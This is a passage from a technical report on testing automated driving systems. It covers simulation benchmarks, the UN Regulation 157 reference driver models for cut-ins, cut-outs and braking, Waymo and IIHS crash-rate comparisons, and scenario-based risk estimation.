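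Simulated camera images may lack useful details that real ones contain. *Bench2Drive-Plan* added a front camera to five planners that already received true positions. In CARLA, four of the five scored slightly lower with the camera. On NAVSIM, which uses real images, three of the five improved, one by 6.9 points. NAVSIM is also open-loop and uses a different score, so image quality may not be the only reason for the difference.

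Technical details of the simulator can affect scores as much as driving ability does. Many planners represent each lane by a fixed number of points, and researchers developed most of these planners for the nuPlan benchmark. Lanes in Bench2Drive are often longer, so the points were too far apart near the car. Using only the nearby part of each lane raised one planner's driving score from 37.80 to 58.78. Vehicle-approval rules therefore call for evidence that a simulation is credible.

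Developers can also tune a system to the test. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Bench2Drive's official training data cover 44 interactive scenarios, the same number as the test. The test routes are separate, but developers can still train a system on the kinds of problem it will meet. The speed-scoring addition, for instance, checks for traffic-light and stop-sign violations, which count towards the traffic-sign score.

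A steady score across these scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of how the system would handle hazards not on the list. Testers could check this by removing one scenario type, such as merging from a slip road, from the training data and then testing the system on it. They would also need to vary the speeds and distances, because a system that has learned one version of a merge may still fail when the approaching car is five metres closer.

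## Human drivers as the standard in cut-in, cut-out and braking tests

No driving system can avoid every collision. If a slow car swerves in two metres ahead of the ego vehicle, braking will not prevent a crash, so testers need a rule for deciding which crashes a system should have avoided. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) bases its rule on what a competent and careful human driver could do. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without input from the driver. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

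The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For three critical scenarios (cut-in, cut-out and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead), the regulation describes simulated human drivers that testers can use to separate preventable cases from unpreventable ones. For cut-ins, it also sets a simple rule based on time to collision (TTC).

### The TTC rule for cut-ins

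A lane-keeping system must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in at a constant forward speed if:

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and TTC is in seconds. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It closes 0.35v metres during the delay and v²/12 metres while braking, and dividing the total by v gives the TTC it needs.

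Testers measure TTC when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. By then, the vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

In the earlier example, a van 40 metres ahead travels 8 metres per second slower than the ego vehicle and moves sideways at 0.8 metres per second. Its side starts 0.8 metres from the edge of the ego vehicle's lane, so it has to move about 1.1 metres to reach the measuring point. This takes 1.4 seconds, during which the gap shrinks to 29 metres and the TTC falls to 3.6 seconds. The rule requires the system to avoid a collision if the TTC at that point is more than 8/12 + 0.35 = 1.02 seconds, as it is here. The same would be true if the van had started 20 metres ahead, but not 19.

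The visibility condition excludes the fastest cut-ins. A van moving sideways at more than about 1.5 metres per second covers the 1.1 metres in less than 0.72 seconds, so the rule does not apply, however large the gap. The system still has a general duty to avoid any collision it safely can.

### A careful driver with fixed delays

The regulation's first reference driver responds to a cut-in as follows:

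1. The driver ignores the other vehicle while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. Once the vehicle leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
4. The braking increases over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop.

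In a cut-out, the 0.4 seconds start when the vehicle ahead leaves the same 0.375-metre zone. In sudden braking, they start when the vehicle ahead decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared. In both cases, the careful driver follows 2 seconds behind.

### A driver who brakes early and gently

The second reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can brake gently before a situation becomes an emergency. It first predicts whether the other vehicle will move across before the ego vehicle has passed it. The van needs 2 seconds to move across, and the ego vehicle needs more than 5 seconds to pass it, so the model detects a possible collision as soon as the van starts to move.

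The model then calculates two risk values between 0 and 1. The proactive value allows for the possibility that the other vehicle will suddenly brake at 7 metres per second squared. If v is now the ego vehicle's speed and u is the other vehicle's speed, the model compares the gap, minus a 2-metre margin, with two distances:

safe distance = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 4) − u² / (2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 6) − u² / (2 × 7)

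In the model, the reaction time is 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking is 4 and the hardest braking is 6. The proactive value rises from 0 at the safe distance to 1 at the unsafe distance. For the van, these distances are 102 and 63 metres, so the value is already 1 when the van starts to move over.

The critical value assumes instead that the other vehicle keeps its speed. It is 0 if the ego vehicle can match that speed with comfortable braking and 1 if even the hardest braking would barely be enough. At the start of the van's cut-in, it would rise from 0 to 1 between gaps of 14 and 11.3 metres. The two values determine the braking, in metres per second squared:

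braking = 4 × proactive value, if the critical value is 0

braking = 4 + 2 × critical value, if the critical value is above 0

This table applies the TTC rule and both reference drivers to the van at three starting gaps. Times count from when the van starts to move over, and distances are the gaps left when the two speeds are equal.

| Starting gap | TTC rule | Careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
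|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Must avoid | Brakes after 3.0 s, 9.5 m left | Brakes after 0.75 s, 25 m left |
| 20 m | Must avoid | Brakes after 1.6 s, 0.5 m left | Brakes after 0.75 s, about 5 m left |
| 17 m | Rule does not apply | Brakes after 1.6 s, collides | Brakes after 0.75 s, about 2 m left |

At 17 metres, the careful driver cannot prevent the collision, but the Fuzzy Safety Model can. The regulation offers both as guidance, so whether a crash in a test counts as the system's fault can depend on which one is used.

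### Why braking and cut-out tests differ from cut-ins

In the regulation's examples at speeds up to 60 km/h, the careful driver avoids every collision in cut-outs and sudden braking. It collides in some cut-ins because the vehicle cutting in can take away the 2-second gap that the driver starts with in the other two scenarios. A system that passes every test would score the same in all three scenarios, even if the tests were not equally difficult.

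The difficulty of a braking test depends heavily on the following distance. At 60 km/h, the regulation lets a lane-keeping system follow as little as 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle immediately brakes at 9.8 metres per second squared, the careful driver stops with about 5 metres to spare when following at 2 seconds, but at 1.6 seconds would need 1.5 metres more than is available and would collide. The regulation still requires the system to avoid this collision, so a system that follows at the minimum distance has to react faster or brake harder than the careful driver.

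At higher speeds, some collisions in cut-outs also become unavoidable. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, found a few at 110 km/h for every driver model they tested. Anticipation did not help because the stationary vehicle was hidden until the vehicle ahead moved aside.

### Four models on German motorways

Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the Fuzzy Safety Model and compared it with the regulation's TTC rule, the careful driver and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye. RSS is meant to ensure that an automated vehicle never causes a crash, though others may still crash into it.

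RSS defines a safe distance ahead and a safe distance to the side. With the settings Mattas and colleagues chose, the safe distance ahead is:

safe distance = 0.75v + ½ × 3 × 0.75² + (v + 3 × 0.75)² / (2 × 6) − u² / (2 × 6)

This distance allows for the ego vehicle accelerating at 3 m/s² during its 0.75-second reaction time, then braking at 6 m/s² while the vehicle ahead also brakes at 6 m/s². For the van, it is about 70 metres. RSS responds only when the distances ahead and to the side are both too small, and in these simulations it then braked as hard as the careful driver.

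The researchers first checked whether each model would avoid collisions that real drivers had avoided. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins from highD, a set of German motorway recordings, using those in which the time to collision (TTC) fell to 5 seconds or less. They then checked for unnecessary braking in 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in adjacent lanes.

| Model | Collisions in 99 cut-ins that drivers avoided | Times it braked for a vehicle that stayed in its lane |
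|---|---|---|
| TTC rule | 14 | 0 |
| Careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the TTC rule or the careful-driver model failed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 metres per second squared. They avoided an emergency by slowing down early. A system that only matched the careful-driver model could therefore crash in situations that ordinary drivers handle with gentle braking.

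The Fuzzy Safety Model braked unnecessarily in 6.5% of the adjacent-lane pairs, about 20 times as often as RSS, but much more gently. The real drivers slowed at least briefly in 78% of these pairs, perhaps often because of other traffic. In a separate set of simulated cut-ins, RSS sometimes caused a collision by braking. In those cases, the other vehicle was moving over so slowly that the ego vehicle would have passed it safely at a constant speed.

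The Fuzzy Safety Model had no failures in 99 cut-ins, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Because highD contains no crashes, the correct answer was always "preventable", and a model that gave that answer every time would also have scored 99 out of 99. Testing whether the model wrongly calls unpreventable cut-ins preventable would require crashes that a careful driver could not have avoided.

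The careful driver in this comparison also differed from the one in the 2023 regulation. Mattas and colleagues had it recognise a cut-in after the other vehicle had moved 0.72 metres beyond the wandering zone, instead of after 0.4 seconds. The two rules are equivalent at a sideways speed of 1.8 metres per second, but at 0.8 metres per second, moving 0.72 metres takes 0.9 seconds. The careful driver was therefore slower to recognise gradual cut-ins, which may account for some of its nine failures.

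### Replaying 38 near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both reference drivers on more dangerous events. Their data came from a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. From 685 cut-in events, they used 38 near-crashes in which the driver braked and distraction played no part. They left out very slow traffic, so the results do not cover cut-ins in a jam.

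The researchers reconstructed the other vehicle's path from video, partly by hand. They then removed the real driver's braking, kept the ego vehicle at a constant speed from that point, and used each reference driver to determine when to brake. The other vehicle always followed its recorded path. If the ego vehicle never braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Real drivers | Careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
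|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Events without braking | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Events in which the model braked before the real driver | – | 7 | 28 |
| Median time of braking | – | 0.5 s after the real driver | 0.7 s before the real driver |
| Share of braking that began while the other vehicle was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

In the three crashes, the other vehicle moved sideways relatively fast, but the careful driver's delays don't depend on that speed. At a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle has moved 0.95 metres by the time the careful driver can brake. At 2 metres per second, it has moved 2.7 metres and is well inside the ego vehicle's lane. Olleja and colleagues suggest making the reference driver respond to sideways speed as well as position, so that it reacts sooner in urgent situations.

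The Fuzzy Safety Model had the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver, and in one it reacted to a vehicle two lanes away. This could make the standard too strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane, then swerves across two seconds later. A model that brakes at the first drift may avoid the crash, while a competent person who sensibly ignored the drift might not. Testers would then wrongly class the crash as one a human could have prevented.

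The real drivers had no crashes partly because the researchers chose near-crashes, which by definition end without a collision. The effect is probably small, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The comparison of braking times may be more biased. Drivers who slow down early may never have a near-crash, so the 38 drivers may have reacted later than a careful driver would. Braking 0.7 seconds before them is therefore not clear evidence of excessive caution.

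The sample is also small. The careful driver crashed in 3 of the 24 events that needed braking, or 13%, with a 95% interval from 4 to 31%. For the Fuzzy Safety Model, the interval runs from 0 to 14%. The study shows that the careful driver can fail where real people succeeded, but gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

*Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (Solin, 2025) used a different standard, the share of cut-in crashes that braking alone could in theory have prevented. Because this limit is physical rather than human, it can show how much better than people a system could do. Researchers are also collecting new data on human reactions. *A critical cut-in unfolds on the CTAG test track* (Digital Mobility Lab, 2025) shows an experiment in Spain that recorded the timing, distances and responses in dangerous lane changes.

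### Cut-ins and cut-outs on test tracks

The United Nations regulation tells approval authorities to include difficult tests and gives two ways to grade their difficulty. Under the careful driver's method, a case is difficult if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent the collision, and unavoidable if braking at 7.6 cannot. Under the Fuzzy Safety Model's method, a cut-in is easy if the proactive value stays at or below 0.85, difficult if the critical value reaches 0.9, and medium otherwise.

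The two methods can give different ratings. The van that starts 40 metres ahead is in the easiest class under the first method, but it is medium under the Fuzzy Safety Model because its proactive value is 1. Testers who report that a system passed "medium" tests therefore need to state which method they used.

Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) tested the Fuzzy Safety Model's grades on a track, using cut-ins that forced the car to slow down. They found that the tests were feasible and that the model effectively sorted preventable cases by difficulty. Such grades could make results from different scenario types easier to compare, provided that "difficult" means about the same in each. Under the regulation, a cut-out or braking case counts as difficult when the critical value reaches 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a cut-in.

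In *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*, UK researchers Leggett and Calcroft (2022) compared track tests with simulations of the same manoeuvres to develop a safety rating for automated lane keeping. No car with such a system was on sale in time, so they used a Toyota C-HR with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The Toyota drove at 60 km/h while either a slower car cut in ahead of it or the car ahead cut out to reveal a stationary vehicle. The researchers varied how quickly the other car changed lanes.

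Track and simulator results agreed well for cut-outs, although the simulated car briefly stopped tracking the stationary vehicle, sped up slightly and then braked hard. For cut-ins, the simulated car consistently braked gently and avoided a collision, but in some track tests the real car did not respond.

Leggett and Calcroft suggest that the simulated sensors detected the other car under ideal conditions, while the real sensors were affected by that car's reflectivity. The simulation also modelled only some of the car's components. A pass in the simulated cut-in tests would have been misleading, even though the same simulation worked well for cut-outs. Testers therefore need to check a simulator against track tests separately for each scenario type.

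The Toyota's failure to respond points to a gap in tests that compare a system with a modelled human driver. Both reference driver models always have the other vehicle's exact position. A real system has to detect the vehicle first, and if it fails to, good braking rules won't help. The failure is not evidence about approved lane-keeping systems, because the Toyota's technology required the driver to stay in charge.

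### What people find dangerous

Avoiding a collision is not the same as making passengers feel safe. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 2,164 people to watch videos of an automated car and rate the most dangerous moment in each clip. The 105 events covered four motorway scenario types:

- the automated car reacts to hard braking ahead;
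- another vehicle merges and then brakes hard;
- another vehicle merges with varying sideways movement;
- the automated car itself merges onto the main road.

The researchers varied the intensity of each type of manoeuvre. They used 141,628 ratings to estimate how the sense of danger rose and fell during each event. They assumed that it followed a typical curve after each manoeuvre, based on a separate simulator study in which people rated danger continuously.

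Clips with similar peak ratings could differ in how long people felt at risk. Perceived risk spiked briefly in some scenario types and was spread over a longer period in others. A single rating for each type, such as 6 out of 10 for merging, would hide this difference. Perceived risk was linked more to signs of conflict between the vehicles while it was rising, and more to signs that the situation was stable again while it was falling.

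He and colleagues checked their method against continuous ratings from 25 people in a simulator. Across nine events, the estimated curves differed from the ratings by an average of 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10. All nine events involved a merging vehicle that braked hard, so the curves for the other three scenario types are less certain. People watching a video may also judge danger differently from passengers in a moving car.

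The Regulation 157 test does not measure this sense of danger. In the 40-metre cut-in, the careful driver model starts braking only when the time to collision (TTC) falls to 2 seconds, and then brakes almost as hard as possible. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoids the same crash with comfortable braking. Both pass, but passengers might feel much safer with the Fuzzy Safety Model.

### What a pass against a modelled human means

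A pass shows that the system avoided a collision that the reference driver would also have avoided, so its significance depends on how good the reference driver is. A system that copied the careful driver exactly would pass every test based on that driver, yet it would have crashed in three of the near-crashes where real people avoided a collision. Failing a test based on the Fuzzy Safety Model does not prove that a system is worse than a competent person, because the model may have braked for a movement that a person would reasonably have ignored.

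Neither reference driver can steer out of danger, so a collision they cannot avoid by braking may still be avoidable by changing lanes. The regulation acknowledges that automated systems may prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by its human standard. The pass mark also ignores the severity of a collision. In an unpreventable case, it treats a system that cuts the impact speed from 50 to 10 km/h the same as one that barely slows, even though the first does far better.

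The regulation's public-road test includes at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic, too few to show that a system handles them reliably. The road test mainly checks normal driving, so the authority also relies on track tests and the manufacturer's evidence.

To compare cut-ins, cut-outs and braking, testers would need to report the pass rate for each, the number of tests at each difficulty level and the smallest gap left in each test. These figures would show whether a system that passed everything had a comfortable margin or only half a metre, like the careful driver in the 20-metre cut-in.

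## Crash records and how often each scenario occurs

A test shows how a system handles a cut-in once it has begun. The number of people injured in cut-ins also depends on how often they occur and how fast the vehicles are moving. Crash records of vehicles in service reflect all three factors, but researchers need to know the miles driven to turn crash counts into rates.

### Waymo's crashes by type

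By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in those areas. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, used the same method over 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.

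These are the current figures for the main types of injury crash:

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
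| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts and treat the human figures as exact. Human drivers cover so many miles that nearly all the random variation comes from Waymo's small counts, but the intervals leave out any error in the human figures.

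Waymo's advantage varies by crash type. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes that operators of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the automated one, so Waymo's high share of these crashes doesn't mean that its cars respond badly when the vehicle ahead brakes. When the automated vehicle was hit with no safety driver on board, it was standing still in 78% of cases and slowing down in only 9%. A driving system has limited control over whether the driver behind is paying attention, so part of the spread in the table reflects which vehicle hit the other.

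For some crash types, the record is still too short to show whether crashes have become less frequent. Airbags went off in 9 head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected, which is compatible with anything from a 68% reduction to a 31% increase. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. That is a clear reduction overall (the interval is 85 to 99%), but three crashes are too few to break down by type.

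The crash types also don't match the scenario types that testers use. For example, a failed response to a cut-in can end as sideways contact or as a front-to-rear crash. The comparison leaves out motorways, so it provides no evidence about motorway merging.

### An independent comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas and years. Allowing for chance, the reduction was roughly 60 to 75%.

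Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The first figure is the closest the crash record comes to a result for sudden braking, although it must rest on very few crashes. The second is a useful check on the method, because the driver behind is usually human whether or not the car in front is Waymo's. Either Waymo's cars are easier to follow than other cars, or something in the comparison favours them.

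The results also varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

### How roads and reporting rules affect the comparison

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, including those without injuries. The figures also cover different years and use different human benchmarks. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so this weighting can raise the human crash rate and increase Waymo's measured advantage.

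The weighting is fairer in principle, because a robotaxi that works in a city centre should be compared with people who drive there. But neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The type of road also matters, so Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated separate human crash rates for motorways and surface streets, which future comparisons can use.

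Raw crash counts are biased against automated vehicles because their operators report more minor crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, NHTSA required operators to report almost any contact, and one report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. Federal reporting thresholds have since moved closer to those for police reports, so a drop in the number of reports after June 2025 does not necessarily mean that driving became safer.

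Waymo corrects the human injury figures for the missing 32%, which raises them by nearly half (1 / 0.68 = 1.47). Without the correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. If the same correction applies to every crash type, the reduction in front-to-rear crashes would fall much further without it, from 48% to 23%, because Waymo's rate for these crashes is closer to the human rate. Drivers may be less likely to report a minor bump from behind than a collision at a junction, in which case a single correction would be wrong for both. The overall result does not depend on the correction, though, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo makes no such correction for those.

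A simpler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look almost 80% more dangerous if its rate were compared with the national rate of 1.9.

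### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most operators do not publish their mileage, but researchers can still study the types of crashes their vehicles have. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles under matched conditions. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, including, according to a news report on Nordot, slowing down and driving straight ahead. But their odds were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times when turning.

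These ratios compare how crashes are distributed across situations, not how often vehicles crash per mile, because every case in the data is a crash. Suppose human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles when driving straight and 1 when turning, and an automated fleet has 0.6 and 0.4. The fleet is safer in both situations, but the odds that one of its crashes happened during a turn are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, twice the human figure of 1 / 3 = 0.33. A ratio near 2 is therefore compatible with a fleet that crashes 60% less often when turning. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding describe crash frequency per distance as crucial.

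The data have two further weaknesses. They mix automated driving with driver assistance, in which a person remains responsible and can take over just before impact. The reports on automated vehicles also include minor contacts that human drivers would seldom report to the police, while the data on human drivers came from police records.

The more recent *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids some of these problems. Jang used a language model to sort operators' crash descriptions into the categories in US crash statistics. The main comparison included only driverless operation, and Jang accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash. The study covered 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 456 or 576 were driverless, depending on the definition.

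Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Under the broader definition of driverless operation, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes. The first result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding on turning, because turning across another vehicle's path is only one kind of turn, and a share of all crashes is not the same as odds under matched conditions. It is also less certain than the second, because Jang could not directly check how accurately the language model recognised crashes of that type.

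Jang's results for rear-end crashes agree with the other studies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, about 12 driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 that were hit from behind (interval 5 to 23). Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead as often as they were hit from behind. The study covers every operator that reports to NHTSA, but Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results mostly describe Waymo.

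The definition of a serious crash can reverse a result. Fleet operators tow any driverless car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted a crash as serious if either vehicle was towed, sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When a crash counted only if the other vehicle was towed, the ratio was 0.34. A failed response to a cut-in can cause a sideswipe, so the definition would determine whether driverless cars looked better or worse than people at handling cut-ins.

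Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. That part of the gap is a real benefit, because fewer people were at risk, but it doesn't measure how well the car drives.

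### From test scores to risk

Crash records become available only after a system is on the road. Before that, developers can estimate its risk from tests by adding up three quantities multiplied together for each scenario type:

risk = sum over scenario types of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Exposure is how often the scenario type occurs per kilometre or hour of driving. Crash probability is the probability that one encounter with the scenario leads to a crash, and severity is the probability that a crash injures someone.

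The scenario type with the lowest score may matter least. The following invented example, in which one in ten missed dangers leads to a crash, shows why.

| Scenario type | Recall in tests | Dangers per million km | Crashes per million km | Injury probability per crash | Injuries per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.80 | 200 | 4.0 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Merging | 0.90 | 50 | 0.5 | 4% | 2 |
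| Cut-in | 0.92 | 100 | 0.8 | 5% | 4 |
| Sudden braking | 0.95 | 300 | 1.5 | 8% | 12 |

Congestion has the lowest recall and the most crashes, but it causes only a tenth of the injuries because the vehicles are moving slowly. Sudden braking has the highest recall and causes 60% of the injuries.

Suppose the developers raise recall in congestion from 0.80 to 0.95. The range of scores shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05, and the system prevents 1.5 injuries per 100 million kilometres. If they instead raise recall in sudden braking from 0.95 to 0.97, the range grows to 0.17, but the system prevents 4.8 injuries. The change that makes the scores less even is the one that protects more people. (The example leaves out false alarms, which can cause crashes of their own if a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind does not react in time.)

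### The risk of cut-ins for a cruise-control system

de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, did this calculation with recorded traffic. Their system was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down to maintain a gap to the vehicle ahead. It also had a collision warning, after which a simulated human driver took over with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds.

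The researchers, most of them at the Dutch institute TNO, proceeded as follows:

1. They took 63 hours of recordings, in which 20 drivers had repeatedly driven a 50-kilometre route of urban roads, rural roads and motorways, and counted how often each scenario type occurred.
2. They estimated how speeds, gaps and braking varied within each type, and drew 10,000 simulated scenarios from these distributions.
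3. They used importance sampling to concentrate further tests on dangerous cases, similar to the 200 simulations with the lowest time to collision.
4. For each collision, they calculated the probability of at least a moderate injury from the change in speed. An impact at 20 metres per second counted as a probability of about 1.2%.
5. They multiplied the average probability of injury per encounter by the exposure.

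The table shows the results with the human driver as a backup and, in the last column, for the system alone.

| Scenario type | Encounters per hour | Injuries per billion encounters | Injuries per billion hours | Same, without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 277 | 5,720 | 231,000 |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | 3,700 | 17,500 | about 18,000 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 98,000 |

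At 4.71 encounters per hour and 0.0000037 injuries per encounter, cut-ins would cause about one injury in 57,000 hours. They made up 16% of the encounters but 75% of the estimated risk.

This order depends on having a driver as a backup. Without one, cut-ins would be the least risky of the three types and braking by far the most risky. The simulated driver prevented about 98% of the injuries when the vehicle ahead braked and nearly all when the car approached a slower vehicle, but almost none in cut-ins. A developer who wanted to remove the driver would therefore have to work on different scenario types from one who kept the driver.

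The simulation probably exaggerates the share of cut-ins. Each simulated cut-in began only when the other vehicle entered the lane, so neither the system nor the driver could respond as it drifted towards the lane. Real drivers in the German motorway recordings described earlier avoided the most severe cut-ins by slowing down early.

The absolute numbers are also uncertain. Simulation error alone is almost half as large as the estimate for braking and about as large as the estimate for slower vehicles. As printed, the injury formula gives people who wear seat belts a higher risk than those who don't, which looks like a sign error. If the calculation contains the same error, it changes the estimates for all three types by about the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

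Road conditions can also change the order. When de Gelder and colleagues limited the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, as on a slippery road, the risk when the vehicle ahead braked rose about fiftyfold, while the risk in cut-ins stayed about the same. If such conditions applied to only 1% of driving, they would raise the average risk from braking vehicles by about half, an increase that a test programme covering only dry roads would miss.

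### Why exposure changes

Exposure figures do not transfer easily from one place to another. In the 63 hours of recordings, the hourly counts did not follow a Poisson distribution, as they would have if scenarios occurred at a constant average rate. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that the rate depends on the road, the surroundings, the driver and the time of day. Cut-ins, for example, are less likely on a rural road than on a motorway. All the recordings came from daytime driving in good weather.

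If the same car moved to a road with twice as many cut-ins and half as many braking vehicles, it would meet fewer scenarios per hour. Its estimated risk would still rise by 63%, even with the same system and test scores.

Countries also differ in their speed limits, the length of their slip roads, the number of motorcycles and the gaps drivers usually leave, all of which affect how often a scenario type occurs and how severe it is. Even within the United States, the human benchmark Waymo uses ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

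A new system can also change how often it encounters each scenario, because other drivers respond to it. A car that leaves a longer gap ahead has more time to brake, but it also gives drivers in the next lane more room to cut in. If people learn that a driverless car always gives way, they may merge closer to it than they would to a human driver. Developers cannot find either effect in recordings of human drivers alone.

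A system that brakes abruptly could cause more drivers to run into it. Jang points out that comparing how often driverless cars hit others with how often others hit them would then make driverless cars look better than they are. The available data don't show this effect in rear-end crashes, where driverless cars were standing still at impact in 52% of cases and human-driven cars in 65%.

In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, 65% of the driverless cars were standing still, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. Among cars without a safety driver that were sideswiped by another vehicle, Wiacek found that 43% had stopped in traffic or elsewhere and another 24% were picking up passengers. Some of these stops may have been unavoidable, but a robotaxi service clearly creates many situations where other drivers have to squeeze past a stationary car. Exposure figures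 from ordinary human driving would make this scenario look rare, so developers have to measure exposure again once their cars are in service.

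## Scenario tests in vehicle approval

Regulators decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide before it can put an automated vehicle on the road. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover automated driving systems that do all the driving while they are switched on. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the two regulations contain identical rules. They are separate because they belong to different treaties.

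Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members approve types of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation falls under a 1998 treaty whose signatories include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members establish a global regulation by vote, and each then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it. A member that cannot do so gives the reason in writing.

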